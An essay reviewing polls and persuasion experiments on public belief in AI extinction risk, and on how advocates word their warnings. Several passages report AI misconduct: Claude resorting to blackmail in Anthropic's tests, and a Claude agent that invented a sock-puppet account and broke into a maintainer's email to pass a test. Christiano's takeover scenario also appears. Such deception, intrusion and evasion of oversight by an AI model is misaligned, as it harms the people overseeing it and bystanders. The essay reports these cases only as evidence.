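Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a spring survey of 1,099 adults, 61 percent expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected the same for their own lives. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 47 percent thought AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, people whose work AI has already changed should give it higher priority than people with similar beliefs whose work it hasn't changed. The Argument did find that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing,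 which are already the most exposed. This evidence is about jobs, though, and people can't gradually become familiar with extinction as they can with changes to their work.

Distance in time may matter as well. Rethink Priorities found that more than twice as many people thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. Someone who expects a disaster in 2070 can rationally vote based on this year's food prices, although doing so might be unwise.

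Advocates tend to suspect that people avoid thinking about what their belief implies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists avoiding thoughts about death among the barriers to action, along with difficulty imagining exponential growth and the lack of any connection between extinction and people's own lives. SmarterArticles describes a person who reads Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. This is weak evidence of denial, because using a chatbot for an email doesn't noticeably change the chance of extinction, and a person who had never taken the warning in would behave the same way.

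If people deny the risk because it frightens them, they should avoid learning more about it, especially as the threat becomes more vivid, whereas indifferent people would just be bored. Researchers could test this by offering people who call extinction likely a choice between a short article about it and an equally dull article about something harmless, and seeing whether they go out of their way to avoid the first. Until someone does this, shallow agreement and distance seem better supported than denial, because polls provide at least some direct evidence for each.

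Low priority doesn't mean that people oppose action. In Politico's poll, 48 percent said that AI was good enough and that developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows them down. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Politicians can expect voters to approve of such measures, but because the issue is a low priority, voters may not notice if the measures never pass.

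### The growing political divide

American liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives' concern has hardly changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives by September 2026.

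Other surveys show a similar shift. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026 the figures had nearly reversed, to 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 percent, so the shift doesn't show in the total. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

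The divide is smaller in some polls. Politico found that 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies psychology and decision-making, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on people's overall concern about AI. Its survey covered many worries, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems, so political groups may still differ on particular ones. In Britain, NatCen (2025) found that political views already shaped opinions of AI's benefits and disadvantages, with people on the right more favourable.

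A political divide matters partly because it is a sign that something other than evidence is affecting what people believe. Liberals and conservatives have lived through the same three years of AI progress, and a superintelligence would presumably be as dangerous to one group as to the other. The polls don't show which side is responding to something other than evidence. Liberals may have learned from the incidents of 2026 while conservatives followed Trump, who dismisses the warnings, or liberals may have come to fear AI because they dislike Trump and the executives who work with him. Dislike of regulation doesn't explain the change very well by itself, because advocates were already asking for regulation in 2023, when conservatives were as concerned as liberals.

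A partisan split could also limit what governments can do. If worry about extinction becomes associated with Democrats, many Republicans will hear the next warning as a Democratic talking point, as the commentator who called Coxon's resignation "an op" already did. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, which neither party is likely to have alone.

So far people disagree less about policy than about the danger. The Rutgers researchers found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents said the government had done too little. Even among Trump voters in Politico's poll, slightly more wanted a pause (44 percent) than wanted to continue building powerful AI for its benefits (40 percent).

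### Commentators and the public

Resistance to the warning may be more common among people who write about AI than among poll respondents. Landymore calls those who doubt the industry's sincerity "a loud minority". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI. Essays making that argument were easy to find in September and October, but only about a quarter of the public agreed with it.

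The contrast is sharpest on the left. Josh Marshall noticed reflexive suspicion among critics who were mostly left-leaning, yet in YouGov's polls liberals are the group whose concern has grown. Those liberals may be rather different people from the critics, but it is still a mistake to infer from a hostile column that its readers agree.

In polls, people who are more familiar with AI tend to be more concerned about it, which weighs against the idea that commentators are more sceptical because they know more. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. In the 2023 comparison, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about any technology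 ending the human race, 43 percent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, as were 41 percent of all adults. These results also weigh against the theory that the public is afraid because it lacks education about AI. However, people who say they know a great deal about AI may not. The Rutgers researchers tested their respondents on twelve statements about AI and found a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew.

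Marshall discussed the 63 percent majority in Politico's poll in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt* (2026) and wrote that majority opinion isn't "a good proxy for reality" on this question. He is right, because most of that majority have never examined the argument, and neither have most of the 22 percent who saw little or no risk.

It is also possible that commentators only seem more hostile than the public. Editors have little reason to publish a column that agrees with the front page, so writers who accept the warning may stay silent while those with a clever way to explain it away get published. A survey could test this by asking a random sample of columnists the same question Public First asked the public.

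## What experiments show about framing and messengers

Polls measure how many people accept the extinction warning. To learn what would change their minds, researchers have to give similar groups of people different messages and compare their reactions. Psychologists have done this since the 1950s with warnings about tooth decay, smoking and disease, and some of the patterns they found ought to apply to AI. The few experiments on AI itself are recent and mostly small.

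### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated hazards such as nuclear power, handguns and bicycles on how risky each was, whether it was new, whether they could control it and how many people it might kill at once. Two qualities accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The first, which Slovic called dread, is high when people feel unable to control a danger that could kill many people. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for dangers that are new, hard to see or poorly understood by scientists.

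Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought something was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths more closely. For example, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

An AI that kills everyone would be about as dreadful as any hazard could be, and *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI in general as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. Slovic's findings therefore predict that many people will fear AI, and polls show that they do. The polls support his findings only weakly, because many other theories predict the same fear, including the theory that AI is dangerous. The findings also don't show that the fear is exaggerated. Deaths per year are a sensible measure of the risk from bicycles,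 but not of the risk from a disaster that could happen only once.

In polls, people who know more about AI tend to be more worried about it. Slovic's results don't show that people fear AI because they know little about it, since he compared hazards with one another, not informed people with uninformed ones. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), included a quiz about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But the quiz may partly have measured worry, since people earned marks for saying that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down.

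### Fear with and without a remedy

In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students lectures on tooth decay, some much more frightening than others. They found that the mildest lecture improved the students' habits most. They thought frightened people defend themselves. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described some people who stopped paying attention, others who forgot or played down the threat, and others who became aggressive towards whoever delivered the message.

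Kim Witte built this idea into a model in 1992. Suppose a woman reads that tetanus can kill her and that she could catch it from a dirty wound. If she thinks the danger is minor or unlikely, she loses interest. If it frightens her, she considers whether a vaccine would work and whether she could get one. If she believes both, she deals with the danger by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, she can still deal with her fear, such as by deciding that the danger is exaggerated or that someone is trying to manipulate her. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls these two responses danger control and fear control.

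Individuals have no equivalent of a vaccine against superintelligence. Someone who hears that it may kill everyone by 2030, and can think of nothing that would help, seems very likely to resort to fear control. If Witte is right, dismissing the warning as "just marketing" may be a way of feeling better.

The evidence for this part of the model is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with about 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by a modest 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who got the frightening message ended up further in that direction than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect.

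Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether frightening people without reassuring them about the remedy backfires or merely works less well. The results supported only the weaker claim, that it works less well. Messages that included some reassurance had an average effect of 0.43. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably made things worse, and very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

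Frightening messages did backfire in some individual studies. In a 2000 experiment by Smalec and Klingle, a frightening message had an effect of 1.40 when it described the recommended action as easy and −0.60 when it described it as difficult. But each figure comes from only 22 people, and results from groups that small vary widely.

The average also doesn't show whether people took the speaker for a liar, which matters for warnings about AI. The studies measured what people thought and did about the danger or its remedy. A warning could persuade most of an audience slightly and make a few people furious with the messenger, and the average would still be positive. So the meta-analysis is evidence against the idea that appeals to fear usually fail, but not against the idea that they drive some listeners to attack the speaker.

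Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kinds of reassurance make frightening messages more effective. Across 158 comparisons, the messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the remedy works and 0.18 when they said nothing about whether it works. Telling people that they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference. However, only one experiment varied this encouragement separately, so it may help more than the result suggests.

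If this applies to AI, advocates should spend less time telling people they can write to their senators and more time explaining why a treaty would work. But 80 percent of the messages were about health, and almost half of the samples were people aged 18 to 22. Fear had an effect of 0.55 in messages about cancer and only 0.06 in messages about the environment and society. One person can do very little to prevent extinction from AI, which makes it more like climate change than cancer. The 0.06 figure comes from just 11 comparisons, but advocates should probably expect an effect closer to it than to the overall average.

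Psychologists still disagree about whether frightening people is an effective way to change their behavior. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that it works only in very rare cases.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that stressing how bad a danger is mainly improves attitudes, while stressing that it could happen to you personally improves intentions and behaviour. This may help explain why so many people accept the extinction warning without giving it priority. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 48.6 percent chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society, but only 24.1 percent did so for the risk to themselves. If AI killed everyone, it would kill them too, so people are presumably thinking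 of other risks or not considering that extinction would include them.

### Speakers who argue against their interest

In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an argument attributed either to a convicted criminal or to a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts had too much power, but he was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more.

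In a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read a speech in favour of protecting the environment, along with a description of the speaker's background or his audience. The speech was more persuasive when the speaker had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience than when his background or audience made his position predictable. Readers who can't attribute a speech to the speaker's situation are more likely to attribute it to the facts.

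Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two suspicions that a speaker may need to overcome. People may suspect him of reporting bias, which means he knows the truth but says what suits him, or of knowledge bias, which means he is honest but his background has distorted his view.

Both suspicions came up in the argument about Jacob Coxon. People who called his resignation a marketing stunt suspected him of reporting bias, and he had a good answer, since he had given up his Anthropic shares. Ben Goertzel pointed out that Coxon had spent time among people worried about AI before he joined a lab. That is a suspicion of knowledge bias, which giving up shares doesn't answer.

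The same speech by an AI executive such as Dario Amodei could persuade a listener who thinks fear drives customers away and annoy one who thinks fear sells AI.

Experiments on frightening messages give mixed evidence about credible speakers. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the results of three articles that varied the source's credibility. In a 1975 experiment by Fukada, with 76 women in each comparison, the effect of fear was as follows:

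| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| No reassurance about the remedy | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Reassurance about the remedy | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Here a credible source helped at least as much as a remedy did, and the message backfired only when it had neither. In a 2012 study by Umeh, the credible source also did better, by 0.25 to 0.06. But in a 2008 study by de Hoog and colleagues, the less credible source did slightly better, with 30 people in each comparison. Credibility is also broader than having nothing to gain, since an expert who is selling something can still be credible.

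People may hold back a warning if they expect to be judged harshly for it. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. A speaker who gives a public warning has probably considered how foolish he may look, so the warning is somewhat better evidence that he is sincere, unless his friends would admire him for it.

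Pollsters have asked people whom they trust on AI, but apparently no published experiment has tested the same extinction warning with different speakers. In Bryson Gillette's poll, the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits, while one in five people trusted nobody. This fits the widespread distrust of AI company leaders, but people don't always know what would persuade them. For example, they may say they trust professors and then find a frightened engineer much more convincing.

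### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin, the moderator, and Soares, the speaker, measured the event's effect on opinions themselves and report it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

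The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after. For one, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 percent to 70 percent.

The size of that change is partly a product of the answer sheet. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the median could jump by 20 points if a few people in the middle moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people whose answers could be compared, 54 didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

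People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The obvious explanation is that people who already know an argument learn little from hearing it again. The fall among experts means almost nothing because it comes from only two people. The table may also be biased, because Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, and people whom Soares had just impressed may have been more willing to admit how little they had known.

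Before Soares spoke, this audience was far more worried than most experts. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5 percent to a similar question, though that question did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. People who spend an evening listening to the author of a book with that title are probably unusually open to its argument, and sceptics might have reacted very differently. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate the effect.

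Even for the people who stayed, comparing answers before and after can't show what caused the change. Soares's arguments may have persuaded them. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, or thought harder about the question the second time. Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of changes is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three. To do so, Kestin and Soares could have sent a random half of the audience to a different talk. They could also have asked everyone again a month later to see whether the change lasted.

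### Human-like language and the "Doomsday" packet

Critics often complain that people fear AI because writers describe it in human terms, with words such as "thinks" and "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) on 815 Americans with no background in computer science. They edited articles about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and recommendation systems (such as the one that suggests films on Netflix) to produce two versions of each. One version said of language models that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

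The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. For language models, 175 people read the human-like version and 162 read the plain one. For recommendation systems, 191 read the human-like version and 190 the plain one. A fifth group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

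Human-like language made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of human control and AI's overall effect on society. It was inconclusive on whether AI would become as good as human teachers. The articles about language models, analysed separately, gave weak evidence of an effect on that outcome and no other. A single session of reading about machines that "think" evidently has no effect, though years of such reading might still have some.

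After reading the Doomsday packet, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change was very strong (a Bayes factor of 147,324), though a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large a change is. People also became less confident that testing could make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37). Their views on whether AI would replace human workers, and on how responsible users and developers were for harm, apparently stayed the same.

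The result on loss of control, the outcome closest to the extinction warning, was inconclusive. This outcome covered statements such as "humans may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI." The packet about catastrophe clearly made people like AI less, but Hou and colleagues can't say whether it made them more likely to believe in the catastrophe. A group of 97 may have been too small to show an effect. Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments did detect a small rise in how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe.

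The result on safety testing is less reliable than its Bayes factor suggests, because people answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set afterward, and the sets were never swapped. If the second set invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The other four groups answered the same questions, so comparing the Doomsday readers with those groups would be a better test than comparing the Doomsday readers' own answers before and after. The result on society is more trustworthy because that question was identical both times.

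The experiment also cannot show which part of the packet worked. Both speakers seemed to be arguing against their own interest, since Hinton had left a well-paid job to speak freely and Anthropic was publishing embarrassing facts about its own product. The packet also contained a good deal of frightening detail. Researchers would need to test separate packets to distinguish these influences.

### Experts who barely moved

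Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar experiment with 111 people who had training or experience in machine learning. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings: an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the myths about AI risk; an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general; and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary WIRED article that didn't mention extinction.

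None of the texts changed the experts' opinions by a statistically significant amount, though opinions trended slightly towards more concern. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing. That might mean they prefer a distinguished colleague to a dramatic story, but Russell's arguments also differed from those in the other texts, so his name may have had nothing to do with it.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, researchers can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect of a frightening message in the older research.

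Field also found that experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried may also read more about AI safety. His own experiment is mild evidence for the second explanation, because he gave experts some of the arguments and their views hardly changed.

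Some of their written comments suggest why. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said the text extrapolated naively from a graph. Field published only a selection of the comments, but these readers were disputing the case for the warning, not asking who had paid for it, so a more trustworthy messenger wouldn't have helped much with them.

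### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Evidence on AI so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New and dreaded hazards seem riskier | Most people polled express concern about AI | Weakly supported |
| People who know less are more afraid (often wrongly inferred from Slovic) | Better-informed people are more worried in polls, and the Harvard newcomers began no more worried than the rest | Contradicted |
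| Frightening messages usually persuade a little and don't backfire | The Harvard audience and the Doomsday readers became more negative about AI; the experts hardly changed | Supported over an hour or so |
| Frightening messages persuade more when they include a remedy that works | None | Untested |
| Without a remedy, some people turn on the messenger | None | Untested |
| Stressing personal danger makes people act | People rate AI as riskier for society than for themselves, but nobody has varied the message | Untested |
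| Speakers persuade more when they argue against their interest | Polls about trust only | Untested |

The predictions that bear most directly on why people explain the warning away are untested, but one experiment could test several of them. Researchers would show everyone the same warning, attributed either to an executive about to sell shares or to an engineer who has just given up hers. Half of the copies would also include a credible plan for preventing the disaster. Researchers would then ask participants whether the danger is real and, separately, why the speaker is talking about it. With about 400 people in each of the four groups, they could reliably detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations. If Witte is right, more people should answer "marketing" to the second question when there is no plan, even when the speaker is the engineer.

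## How advocates have changed their message

Advocates have had to choose their words without such experiments, mostly by arguing with one another about what would put strangers off. For years, many of them thought that reminding people of *The Terminator* would.

### Disowning the film

In the *Terminator* films, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends an android back in time to keep the survivors from winning. In March 2021, on the podcast The Weeds, Matthew Yglesias played the journalist Kelsey Piper a clip from the second film and asked whether AI risk was like that "for real". Piper said it didn't look much like *Terminator*. She thought such films had damaged work on the problem, because people who imagine robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" will find the subject ridiculous. Yudkowsky had complained in 2018 about journalists who put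 a picture of the Terminator on every article.

Opponents exploit the image of a robot army. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes a US congressman who argued for light regulation on the grounds that AI's dangers don't include "an army of evil robots". Butterick calls this the Skynet fallacy, because a hostile AI could fight in ways that take fewer resources than manufacturing humanoid soldiers.

In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the people disowning the film had misremembered it, and that Skynet doesn't hate anybody (skluug, 2022). In the first film it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. Advocates make the same argument when they say that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The time travel is silly,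 but people who ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator* aren't asking about that. The films do leave out superintelligence, since humans and machines fight a roughly even war, but this would make the real danger worse than the one in the films, not different in kind.

The post also accuses advocates of motivated reasoning. People think *Terminator* is silly, and advocates don't want to seem silly, so they say AI risk is nothing like it. But an advocate who says this and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave his listener wondering whether he is hiding something, which is a bad impression to give anyone already looking for a hidden motive.

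Yglesias took up the argument in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). He wanted to keep Skynet and drop the android. He suggested that a safety researcher who is asked by a stranger whether his job is about the Terminator should answer "Basically!" and then explain that the worry is a defence system that decides humanity is the threat. Yglesias also noticed that AI researchers who aren't worried find the films annoying, and he took this as good evidence that the worried ones should embrace them. That doesn't follow, because the films could annoy researchers by being misleading. A BBC article he quotes compares them to *Jaws*, which taught a generation to fear sharks far more than the danger warrants.

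Both writers hoped films could build support for precautions. The forum post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids, which gained political attention in the 1990s after *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. But astronomers had also just watched a comet hit Jupiter, and Ord wasn't optimistic that the success could be repeated with other dangers.

Comparisons to *The Terminator* persist despite attempts to get rid of them. TIME (2023) described Yudkowsky's field as an attempt to prevent "Terminator-like scenarios", and Jacob Coxon brought up the film unprompted. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, explains that experts and the public both borrow from fiction because history has few examples of technology nearly ending the world. Whether the comparison makes people more or less likely to believe the warning is still a matter of opinion.

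### Finding a name

Advocates have had even more trouble deciding what to call the subject. In *Alignment and safety part one*, David Krueger, an AI researcher and a founding research director of the UK government's AI institute, argues that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked. More researchers became willing to say they worked on AI safety, but many of them meant problems like car crashes rather than extinction.

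Others then preferred "AI alignment", which referred to the narrower problem of giving a very capable AI the goals its makers intend. Krueger's second essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, blames the success of language models for changing the term's meaning. GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, only continued whatever text a user gave it. To get the French for "apple", a user might type a list of fruits in English and French, ending with "apple" and a blank. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that follow instructions, and "alignment" came to mean getting chatbots to do that.

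Krueger thinks the new meaning of "alignment" makes the situation sound safer than it is. When a company calls a model aligned, it means the model seems aligned to the people who tested it. Checking what the model would do with more power is a separate problem, which he thinks may be harder. Some researchers now use the word to distance themselves from warnings of catastrophe. One told Krueger that he did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

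Yudkowsky's answer was "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name so blunt that nobody with a milder concern would want to borrow it, but few other people wanted to use it either. When MIRI (2023), the institute Yudkowsky founded, used the term that March, it added "alignment" in brackets so that readers would know what it meant. Using the name also commits a person to a strong claim. Someone who expects a rogue AI to take control but leave survivors can't honestly use it, nor can someone who is unsure whether anyone would survive.

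A more sober option is "AI existential safety". In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch recommends being explicit about existential safety because people can care about surviving without joining effective altruism or accepting longtermism. He also dislikes language that makes the danger sound far off and therefore easy to postpone. But people shorten the term to "AI safety", which drops the explicit reference to existential risk and returns to the wording used in 2015.

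Advocates had broadened the meaning of "safety" to win allies, but by then those allies' political opponents had turned against the word too. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests conflated it with "wokeness", which was easier because early work on making language models safe had concentrated on racial and gender bias. In Britain, a Labour government dropped the word from its AI institute's name for its own reasons. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reports the new name as a shift towards defending against cyberattacks. The American institute lost the word in June 2025, when the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

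Most people know these advocates by their opponents' name for them, "doomers". Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, objects that relatively few people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of power-plant regulation "electricity doomers". The word also describes a temperament rather than a claim, so calling someone a doomer already explains their warning as a product of pessimism.

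### Choosing who speaks

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to establish who believed the warning by getting as many eminent people as possible to sign one sentence. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and then compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it.

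Some signatories also disagreed about extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, saw headlines about experts warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and wrote within days that he didn't think it would. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He concluded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

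One careless signature doesn't discredit the others. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have explained their alarming views at length. But the statement is better evidence that many experts wanted governments to take AI seriously than that they all thought extinction was likely. It was also too short to explain why the heads of AI companies had signed, and many critics assumed the motive was marketing.

By 2026, the most prominent speakers were people inside the companies, such as Coxon and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They could describe what colleagues said in private, which an outside professor couldn't. They could also be embarrassingly frank. Evan Hubinger admitted in his reply to Coxon that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. That admission seems unlikely to sell subscriptions,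 and it also gave frightened readers no remedy to consider.

The Hinton Lectures in Toronto combined a famous scientist with an insider. From 9 to 11 November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton hosted Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The AI Safety Foundation's programme, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, gives one evening each to alignment, human oversight and international governance. The presenting sponsor was the insurer Manulife, whose chief AI officer sat on a panel. A critic could cite Christiano's board seat, or the role of Google DeepMind's Shane Legg in choosing the lecturers, as evidence of industry influence.

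Christiano's message differed from earlier ones in several ways. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He then defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people as unable to stop them as one citizen is to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

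He also gave a real example of AI doing something alarming. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers stood in its way, it invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable and broke into a maintainer's email, as Shivaune Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. The agent was only trying to pass a test, but lying to people who stand in the way of a task is much closer to the premise under dispute than a thought experiment about strawberries.

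A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. A pause would hurt OpenAI considerably, so his seat on its foundation's board arguably makes him more believable on this point.

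Precise statements soon lose their precision when people repeat them. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but Wells's subheading was "AI will probably kill most of us". The most likely cause of death isn't necessarily a probable one. If someone had a 30 percent chance of dying from AI and a 20 percent chance each of dying from heart disease and cancer, AI would be the most likely cause, but the person would still probably die of something else.

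### How bluntly to put it

In April 2022 Yudkowsky publicly admitted defeat in the effort to prevent a catastrophe, and he then became much better known. His 2023 article in Time magazine called for a total halt to AI development and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, it led a reporter to ask about AI safety at a presidential press briefing. A more guarded article might not have prompted the question.

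The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the whole warning in six words. It names the act to prevent, and readers can't be left wondering, as Schneier was, whether extinction was really the point. But it also claims near-certainty, while the 2023 statement claimed only a risk. Many people who think the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent want the same treaties as Yudkowsky but can't repeat his title without overstating what they believe.

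Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the research group Palisade, learned to be blunt by talking to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He found that nobody understood "mesa-optimizers" or "recursive self-improvement", but that people were curious when he said, "I think we might all die." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, describes this as his breakthrough. People can be curious about a claim without believing it, so their interest doesn't show how many he convinced.

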